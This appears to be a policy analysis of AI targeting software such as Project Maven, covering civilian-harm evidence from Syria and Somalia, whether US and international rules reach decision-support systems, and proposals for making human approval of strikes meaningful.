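The public account of a strike in Syria connects Maven to a particular target much more directly. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, friends were driving a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

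Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that helicopters arrived and "suddenly, we were hit". The attack tore off his right arm, partly disabled his left hand and killed his two friends. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

Based on the public account, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The detection did not show who was inside or whether they threatened the raid. The commander had to judge that, and was wrong if Barakat's account is true. A test of Maven's accuracy would still have counted the detection as a success, because the model found a vehicle that people had overlooked.

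The detection may also have contributed to the mistake, since without it the commander might never have had to decide about that vehicle. A vehicle that suddenly appears on a screen near friendly troops during a raid looks more threatening than one that observers have followed from an olive press. If the vehicle had carried fighters, the same detection might have saved American lives. A better detector gives commanders more decisions to make, so the harm depends on how well they can tell a threat from a car full of labourers. The public account does not include what this commander could see, how long the decision took or whether a drone could have taken a closer look, so it shows that the commander formally authorized the attack but not that they had substantive control over it.

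### Before and after Maven in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Airwars tried to find out using data from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi's (2026) *Maven's dawn*, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compares alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. The counts below are Airwars' own, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

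| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

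The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, because the numbers are small. About nine of the earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians. At that rate, about 22 of the 153 later strikes would have done so, compared with the 31 or more that Airwars recorded.

A larger difficulty is that the rules changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the requirements that US forces there have near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more widely. Each of these changes could have increased strikes or deaths without any software. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it could have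 had the same effect.

People outside the government also can't tell which of the 153 strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on drone footage from there. If the models performed that badly in Somalia, they probably found few targets that analysts would have missed, and Maven may have made little difference either way.

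The counts also depend on which force is blamed for each strike. According to a 2024 critique in Hiiraan Online, Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. The critique examined data from 2023, so it does not directly challenge the figures for 2015 to 2019. But the two periods in the comparison have a combined minimum of 104 deaths, while Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The analysis must have used a wider definition or different data from that page. The page lists only five civilian deaths for which the US military accepts responsibility.

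Airwars concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, and its data support that. The data do not show that Maven increased harm either, because the analysis cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of policy and a faster pace of strikes. Maven could even have reduced harm. If the looser rules alone would have raised deaths to 0.8 per strike, for instance, Maven might have brought them down to the 0.52 in the table.

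The Pentagon could separate them better by comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but outsiders are losing information they used to have. DeCamp's (2026) *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* reports that US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026.

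### The case that AI protects civilians

When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about the Somalia figures, a spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool Palantir has demonstrated for this purpose, which makes an operator check for schools, hospitals and housing near a proposed target. The software searches within a chosen distance of the target, always using the military's global No Strike List of protected sites along with any other data sets the user selects. Optional AI tools can add signs of civilians from phone locations, photographs, news and aid workers' reports, which staff could not read fast enough without help.

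The tool addresses the kind of mistake that killed the children in Minab. The magazine notes that the No Strike List can be out of date, so a search that relied on it might have missed the school. But software that compared the old record with a picture of a playground might have caught the contradiction. The benefit depends on how the army sets up the search, since users choose the distance, most of the data and the number of checks. A commander in a hurry could ask for one check within a small radius.

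David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, makes a different argument for such tools. He says planners fighting Islamic State told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because the rules for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Software that found the civilians sooner could give commanders the same assurance with less delay, which would be a gain if the army kept its standard. In Somalia, however, the administration relaxed the standard at about the time Maven arrived.

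Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, also thinks AI could help armies harm fewer civilians, for example by modelling damage to essential infrastructure. But she sees a tension between AI's speed and the time needed to understand who lives around a target. The magazine's evidence is a demonstration and expert opinion, with no figures on whether units that used the tools harmed fewer civilians. The case for AI is therefore no better tested than the case against it, although it is plausible that the tools could reduce harm in this way, and the army could measure whether they do.

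Deptula says he embraces these tools, but he would not use them to choose targets in a war with China. He expects such a war to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and thinks the most valuable ones, such as commanders in deep bunkers, would be far from civilians. The first day of the war with Iran had more than 1,000 targets, including a school beside a naval base.

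## Do the rules reach a system that does not fire?

The UN mission judged the Minab strike under the laws of war, which bind the people who plan and approve an attack whatever software they use. Nearly all rules about the technology itself apply only to weapons, so the makers and users of a targeting program can often correctly say that the rules do not cover it. But if an army connects the same program to a launcher, that may bring it under those rules, even if the code that finds targets stays the same.

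### What the Pentagon's directive covers

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers the design, testing, purchase and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems".

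Whether the directive covers Maven therefore depends on whether Maven is a weapon system, a term defined not in the directive but in a separate Pentagon dictionary. General Donahue agreed that Maven is a weapons system, but his remark to a journalist does not settle its status under the directive. A program that only displays recommendations contains no weapon, so the most natural reading of the directive excludes it.

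The directive classifies the weapons it covers by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may use software to find and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected targets and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over which targets are selected.

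That list of permitted functions describes Maven quite well. The directive's drafters clearly considered software that proposes targets, but only as part of a weapon.

The definitions also leave a gap. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". If software does that and an officer merely accepts the result, the weapon is not semi-autonomous, because no operator selected the target. It isn't autonomous either, because an operator had to intervene before it fired. The Pentagon presumably avoids this problem by treating acceptance as selection. That works for sorting weapons, but it means a weapon's category doesn't depend on how closely the officer checked the software's result.

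### From a screen to a launcher

The table applies the definitions to five ways of connecting the same software to a weapon. Its classifications are interpretations of the text, because the Pentagon has not published rulings on particular targeting programs.

| Connection between software and weapon | Category | Must the design allow human judgment? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer reads the recommendation and phones a gun crew | The software is not a weapon system | No | No |
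| The software messages a jet, and the pilot decides whether to release a homing missile | The missile is probably semi-autonomous; the software's status is unclear | Yes for the missile, unclear for the software | No |
| Approving one launcher on the screen fires the weapon | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| Approving "any launcher in the valley" starts a series of automatic strikes | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
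| The software picks a launcher and fires with no approval | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |

Two officers can use the same program and press the same key, but one officer's approval fires the weapon and the other phones a gun crew. Only the system that fires the weapon has to meet the directive's standards, although either officer could strike the same water truck by mistake.

The jet is the hardest case, and it resembles the link that Palantir's staff described to Rozouvan. If a message goes straight into the aircraft's fire-control computer, there is a good argument that the software has become part of the weapon system, because cuing targets to an operator is one of the functions the directive lists. The argument is weaker if people in an air operations center receive the message first and decide what to do with it. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon system needs senior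 approval, but only when one of the services or another qualifying body asks.

The directive excludes unguided munitions, so somebody could argue that it does not apply when the software fires ordinary shells from a howitzer, even if no person approves anything. That would be strange, since an unguided shell is at least as dangerous to bystanders as a guided one. The better reading is probably that the exclusion covers the shell, not the system that aims it.

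The category can also depend on how an army uses a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target, so the drones reportedly operate as semi-autonomous weapons even though they could be autonomous ones. An army could drop that restriction much faster than it could build a new drone. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring commanders to get senior approval before they use or modify a weapon in any way that needs it.

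### One launcher or any launcher

A "specific target group" is a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class or a type, such as one model of tank, does not count. An officer who approves "these four launchers on the road" has selected a specific group, but one who approves "any launcher in the valley" has only named a type. A weapon that then finds and strikes launchers by itself is autonomous.

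If the valley has no civilians, the second officer may have more real control than the first, who may not have looked closely at any of the four. The directive doesn't forbid a weapon that can strike any launcher in the valley. It requires senior officials to review the weapon, which is reasonable because somebody should check whether the limits are tight enough.

Groups also change after an officer has approved them. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If so, they have to identify those tanks, and the tanks they select could include one from another unit or one whose crew is surrendering.

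The definition is even harder to apply to people. Suppose software lists the 300 people in a district with a risk score of nine or above, and an officer approves the whole list at once. "Everyone with a score of nine or above" looks like a class, so a weapon that struck whoever met that description would be autonomous. But the 300 people on the list are a discrete group, because each is named, so a weapon that struck only them might count as semi-autonomous, even though both descriptions cover the same people. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that the directive's examples of a group, a flight of aircraft or a flotilla of ships, move and fight together, while 300 people scattered across a district do not. The directive sets no maximum size for a group and does not specify what the operator must know about its members.

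### What the directive demands

Once the directive applies, the weapon's design must allow appropriate human judgment, and the weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy that adapts. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. The people who work with it must be able to understand and audit its technology and data sources, and operators need certified training.

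Targeting software could benefit from some of these rules. At Minab, staff worked from a database record that was years out of date. A program required to make its data sources auditable might have shown them the record's age, though they would still have had to check it.

Most of the duties, however, concern design. A program can let an officer open the video, question the label and refuse the strike, but the army can still allow only eighteen seconds per target. The directive requires the people who use a weapon to take "appropriate care" and to comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but it sets no minimum time per target or maximum number of targets.

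The strictest requirement is the senior review, in which three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon's interface, doctrine and training have been shown in practice to allow appropriate human judgment. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the process for an urgent military need.

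Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are certain supervised defences that protect bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. When the current version of the directive came out, Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, ran the Pentagon office that receives the review requests. He said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

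Exempting semi-autonomous weapons makes sense because three of the Pentagon's busiest officials cannot study every homing missile. But the exemption also gives developers an incentive to keep an approval button, whether or not anybody uses it to refuse. A system that finds launchers, ranks them and aims the weapon avoids both reviews if it has the button, but needs six signatures if it doesn't. No public evidence shows that a developer has added a token approval step for this reason, but little in the directive would prevent it.

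NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing for it. This is fair for AI that recommends targets from outside the weapon, but too strong for AI inside weapon systems, since the directive requires tests of whether that AI is robust and whether the army can quickly reprogram it.

Such software does come under the Pentagon's general AI principles, which the directive reproduces and which cover all of the department's AI capabilities. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", traceable methods and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These aims are sensible, but the principles have no equivalent of the senior review, so a program's own managers may be the only people who judge whether it complies.

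### An update without a public text

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and requires a review every year after that.

By early December, three months after the deadline, no updated text was public. The order was to "issue" an update, which need not mean publishing it, so a new version may already be in force inside the Pentagon. Until one is public, outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed, and they can check a system only against the 2023 text.

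The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a lighter senior review, but it also requires every AI technology they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. That requirement applies to AI in general, so unlike the directive, it covers decision support. But the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An army could meet that definition by fixing a model after it had mistaken a water truck for a launcher and the driver had been killed.

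The memorandum also ordered a separate policy, due on the same day, to govern AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. That policy may matter more for Maven than the directive does, because its rules could apply to targeting software whether or not it counts as a weapon. A classified annex was due at the same time, so some of the relevant rules may stay secret.

People outside the Pentagon have asked for the update to cover recommendations. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) sent Defense Secretary Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. One asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and another asked which staff would handle the risk such systems pose to civilians. Just Security argues that the definitions need only modest changes, but that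 the Pentagon should clarify where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system. The same rules would then apply whether an officer phones a gun crew or gives an approval that fires the weapon. The rules would also have to define where the chain begins. The satellite-image model, the population database and the program that tracks aircraft fuel all contribute to a strike, and if each counted as part of a weapon, the senior officials would have far too much to review. A narrower rule could cover software that identifies a particular person or object as a target, which would still include Maven, Gospel and Lavender if the accounts of how they work are right.

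### The Senate's proposals

Congress could settle some of this by law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in the summer of 2026 a Senate committee approved provisions for the 2027 defence authorization bill, which sets military policy each year. The provisions cover human supervision, ways to stop a system, records of how it selects targets, and a repository of incidents.

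The Pentagon could not rewrite or waive a law by itself, as it can the directive. The records would be especially useful for targeting software, but if the duty to keep them applies only to weapons that select and engage targets, the law would not require any for a strike that Maven recommended and an officer approved. Committee approval is an early stage, and the full Senate and the House of Representatives must still agree on a single text before any of it can become law.

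### The talks in Geneva

The long-running talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on the "elements" of a possible agreement.

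GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology. Working together, the parts can identify a target, select it and engage it with no human stepping in. This wording could cover a targeting program in one country and a launcher in another, as Article 36 urged in 2013, provided that they work as one system with nobody in between. Software that only recommends targets falls outside it, both because it includes no weapon and because a person intervenes before the strike.

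The word "identify" was a late and disputed addition. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, says that an earlier draft required only that a system could "select and engage" a target, and that the choice of functions was one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. Each added function can narrow the category. If an analyst confirms that twenty vehicles are launchers, and software then chooses which of them to strike and fires, a government could argue that the system is not an autonomous weapon because a person identified the targets. Others would answer that the system still has to recognise each launcher again before it fires.

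Delegates also argued about the phrase "moment of engagement", which Japan's delegate called very specific, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The more a text focuses on that moment, the less it covers how a target got onto the list.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that the text was not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the group's Dutch chair summarised it at a preparatory meeting the following week. The elements he listed describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirm that the laws of war apply. They also call for human judgment and control, require that people can understand a weapon's use and likely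 effects, and deal with risks and accountability, but he did not list decision support.

Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia's delegate accepted that human control was important but said that each state should decide what form it takes. Such a rule would have much the same weakness as the American standard, which also leaves armies to judge themselves.

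The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the experts' draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Around 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

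The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, leaving open whether it will be binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but allowed that the glass might be half empty. Beatrice Fihn, who runs the advocacy group Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both descriptions seem fair, because the states now have an agreed text and a date, but any one of them can still prevent a treaty.

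The dispute in November was over whether to negotiate binding rules on weapons that work without human control. Neither side's reported proposals mention decision support. The pressure to include it comes mostly from researchers such as Amoroso and colleagues, from DiNapoli, and in Washington from Gallego and the CSIS paper. Diplomats have practical reasons to leave it out, since they could barely agree about weapons that fire by themselves, and most armies already use some kind of planning software. But a treaty that leaves out decision support could push armies towards it. An army that had to give up an autonomous weapon could keep the system and add an officer who approves every target in two seconds.

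### What the Red Cross wants to ban

ICRC (2026), a working paper for the experts' last session, proposes stricter rules than the experts agreed on. It recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military "by nature". A rocket launcher is military by nature, but a house where fighters are sleeping is at most a military objective because of how they use it, so an autonomous weapon could attack the launcher but not the house.

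If a weapon automatically attacked anyone with a high enough Lavender score, it would target humans directly, and the ban would apply. If an officer first spent 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, the ban probably would not apply, because a human had intervened. The laws of war would still forbid the attack if the man was a civilian, but the ban would add no further restriction.

Two existing texts come closer to covering systems that recommend targets. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to check whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful. On a broad reading, software that changes how an army chooses its targets could count as a means or method of warfare. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI generally,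 including decision support. It also calls for training the people who use or approve such systems to guard against automation bias. But the declaration is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the Protocol.

### What suppliers can forbid

A company can set limits that no government has agreed to, because a contract can restrict any use that both sides name. Early in 2026, the Pentagon moved to end this practice with a policy that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States.

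Neither of Anthropic's limits covered targeting support, and as far as the reported terms show, the company was not asking the Pentagon to stop using Claude in Maven to summarise intelligence or propose courses of action. A contract that forbids only fully autonomous weapons lets a model rank launchers, describe a road as empty and recommend a jet, provided an officer approves the strike. Anthropic may have had good reasons to draw the line there, since it objected to weapons that attack without a person's decision. But under such a contract, the protection of civilians depends on how well the officer reviews the model's output.

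The limit also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. According to Just Security, the directive's definitions became part of the dispute. If a contract relies on them, the Pentagon can change what the contract forbids by rewriting its own policy. For example, a new definition of "specific target group" that included every launcher in a valley would reclassify some autonomous weapons as semi-autonomous, so a supplier's ban would no longer apply to them.

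A company that accepts "any lawful use" has no such limit, though an individual contract may add conditions. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the directive permits them after review, so a supplier that has accepted those terms has little ground to object to its product being used in one. It has even less ground to object to targeting support, which does not need the review.

NSPM-11 strengthens the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The rule extends to subcontractors, so it could apply to a model that reaches the Pentagon inside another company's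 platform, as Claude did. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz write that the termination rule is widely seen as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

The government's case is strong when a supplier might switch off software the military is using. A crew under missile attack should not lose its software because a company changed its mind, and voters cannot remove a chief executive the way they can a president. The case is weaker when both sides accept the limits at the start, because the Pentagon can decline to sign and buy another model.

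The ban on disabling a system also has a drawback. A supplier may be the first to discover that its model confuses water trucks with launchers in dusty weather. Under NSPM-11, it can warn the Pentagon and offer a repair, but it should have no way to withdraw the model on its own authority. The military decides whether to stop using it, and its officers may have a thousand targets to approve that day.

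## What would make the approval a real decision?

No current rule sets how long an approver must have for each target or what the screen must show. An army that wants approvals to stop wrong strikes has to design the approval step itself. Soldiers, lawyers and psychologists have suggested ways to do this, but few have tested their ideas on people who approve real strikes.

### Tests for the approver

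Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), an essay by the defence analyst Khyati Singh, proposes three tests. The comprehension test is whether the approver can explain why the system recommends this target. The approver doesn't need to understand code, but must know what data the system uses, what makes it flag something and where it fails. For example, the system may be unable to tell a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. The time test is whether the approver has enough time for a real legal assessment. The legal agency test is whether the approver can dismiss any recommendation, however high the system's confidence, because of what they know about the situation.

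An officer passes the comprehension test if they can point to the launch rail in the image and know that this model confuses launchers with water trucks in dusty weather, but fails if they can only report that "the software gives launcher, 94 percent." Singh offers no data, and an officer could learn to recite a good explanation without checking it. The tests are still useful because an army can apply them in training, before anyone has been killed.

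Two British defence scientists, Boardman and McNeish, want to write similar demands into contracts. Their paper, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describes draft requirements from a NATO research group. One is that a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project replaces the bracketed words with something measurable and then tests it with users. A project could specify eighteen seconds, but it would then have to show that trained officers can understand, decide and act in that time.

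The US military has no equivalent step. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical targeting program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. It finds no fixed mechanism for verifying, before the program enters its execution phase, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible.

### Procedures for a targeting cell

The Cove, which describes a commander with ninety seconds to authorize a strike, offers five draft procedures that units can adapt until Australian doctrine is updated. It reports no trials of these procedures.

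| Procedure | What people would do differently | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call and response | The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's name and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each | People can recite without thinking |
| Bias flag | Somebody tags the target if the model's training data is suspect or the model has recently changed | The flag does not stop the strike, and in a coalition most targets may carry it |
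| Second pair of eyes | A second officer must approve strikes above a set threshold, such as one for civilian harm | The second officer may defer to the first |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer asks five set questions | With thirty seconds for advice, each question gets six |
| After-action trigger | The unit records the model, its confidence and the checks people made | It can help only with later targets |

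The last question in the legal officer's script is the most promising: "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" It makes the commander look for missing information, and a commander who would ask whether anyone is in the house has a reason to wait.

The evidence that a second reviewer helps is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people searched images for rare items. Adding a second searcher made people less likely to miss the items in some experiments but not in others. A second officer who cannot see the first one's decision would at least have to form a view.

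### What the screen shows

The easiest change is to show how old each piece of information is and where it came from. If the target record for Minab had displayed the date when somebody last compared it with a satellite image, staff would have had a reason to look again. People seem to want this information. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on checking claims with AI, participants tried to work out how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had hidden the sources' identities.

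The same experiment bears on whether to show evidence or explanations. Participants could click to open the documents behind the AI's verdict. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they relied on this evidence in every condition, but used it less when the AI also gave a written explanation, and went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed. A fluent but wrong explanation could therefore keep an officer from opening the video.

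An experiment with Australian officer cadets lends some support to showing the raw picture. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 cadets watch video clips as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. In each clip, a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of a computer-vision model, some of them wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference. The cadets could see the stranger for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be inaccurate.

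That is reassuring about wrong labels, but correct labels did not measurably help either. In one set of clips, the cadets wrongly decided to shoot a stranger holding a camera much more often than they wrongly decided not to shoot one holding a rifle. Showing people the picture lets them overrule the software, whether it is right or wrong.

Explanations had a different effect in a much larger military study. *Black Box Warfare* tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting interface, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human analysts than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed this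 difference. He found no automation bias, which, like the West Point results, counts against the idea that soldiers always defer to machines. But willingness to approve strikes doesn't show how often people catch wrong recommendations, and an explanation that makes them more comfortable with the software's advice helps only when the advice is right.

Explanations work best when they make checking quick. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. For the launcher, a link to the original image with the launch rail marked would probably be more useful than a paragraph explaining the model's high confidence.

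### Another source, and a reason to refuse

A stricter rule would block approval until somebody attached a second source that the software had not used. For a truck, this could be a patrol's report. For a man flagged through his phone, it could be a sighting by someone who knew him, which might reveal that he had borrowed the phone from his brother. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure, so the rule would stop some strikes on real fighters, as well as strikes for which the only evidence was the software's score.

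The screen could also show reasons against the strike. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recommends two tools for this: "reflection machines", which question the user, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the recommendation. The civilian search in Palantir's tool, described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, already does part of this. A fuller version might prompt the user to consider what else the vehicle could be. Just Security recalls two strikes on civilian cars after people had loaded them with what turned out to be jugs of water. An observer who expected a car bomb could easily mistake the jugs for part of one, so somebody needed to suggest that they might contain water.

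Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. They cite a flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist prompted pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters did so even though their instruments contradicted the checklist, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. Displaying a reason against the machine's recommendation helps people who would not otherwise look for one, but it may do little for someone who trusts the software more than the instruments.

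Nor can a display of doubts make up for options that, as War on the Rocks (2026) puts it, "never appear at all".

One way round this is to make people commit to a view before they see the system's. The analyst would label the shape before the yellow box appeared, and the officer would choose a weapon before seeing the ranking. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes deciding first as the best-studied structural remedy for overreliance, but notes that people prefer and trust designs without it. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, and none of the three forcing measures tested reduced bias from the AI's advice.

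Forcing takes time, but better design doesn't have to. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), 32 professional pilots worked on realistic decisions about diverting a flight. Continuous help with gathering information, combined with recommendations, let them decide faster and think further beyond the system's limits. An officer who has followed a road on a well-designed display for an hour may need only a few seconds to judge a launcher that appears there.

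None of this helps an officer who is afraid to refuse. Refusing should take no more clicks than approving, and if the program requires a written reason for either, it should require one for both. A third button, "look again", would suit officers who are unsure. The organisation matters as much as the buttons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding a system must carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". That will be hard in a profession that prizes speed, because if commanders judge a cell by its speed, every refusal makes its figures worse. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, calls time the most compelling measure of AI's performance in targeting, although he also wants doctrine to specify the points where a person must intervene.

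### Planted false targets

An army can find out whether any of these measures works by planting mistakes. It could put old footage of a water truck into the queue, label it "launcher" and see whether the reviewer rejects it. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, with X-ray systems that project fictional guns and bombs onto images of real luggage, then tell the screener that the threat was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88 percent at one European airport. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain screeners who fall below a minimum, and those screeners must pass a test before resuming work.

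Planted items can also help reviewers detect real ones. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of the real targets from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no significant rise in false alarms. But in an earlier experiment, students who were shown only one of the two letters as a planted target got no better at finding the other. Similarly, practising on mislabelled water trucks may not make officers better at noticing a school.

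The planted errors also have to look real. Screeners judged 34 percent of the airport images to be flawed or implausible, such as one with a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. An army could also improve its figures just by planting obvious mistakes. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55 percent of the largest planted errors but 29 percent of the smallest. The army should plant correct targets as well, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

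A useful measurement needs a fair number of planted targets. If reviewers catch 9 of 20, the measured rate is 45 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 23 to 67 percent. If they catch 180 of 400, the range narrows to about 40 to 50 percent. A cell that reviews 1,000 targets a day and plants 20 more would need 20 days to reach 400.

The obvious danger of planting false targets as a test is that somebody fires at one. The program must discard the false target after approval and before a fire command goes out, which is simple if the two steps are separate. Where approval itself releases the weapon, an army should run the test only in exercises.

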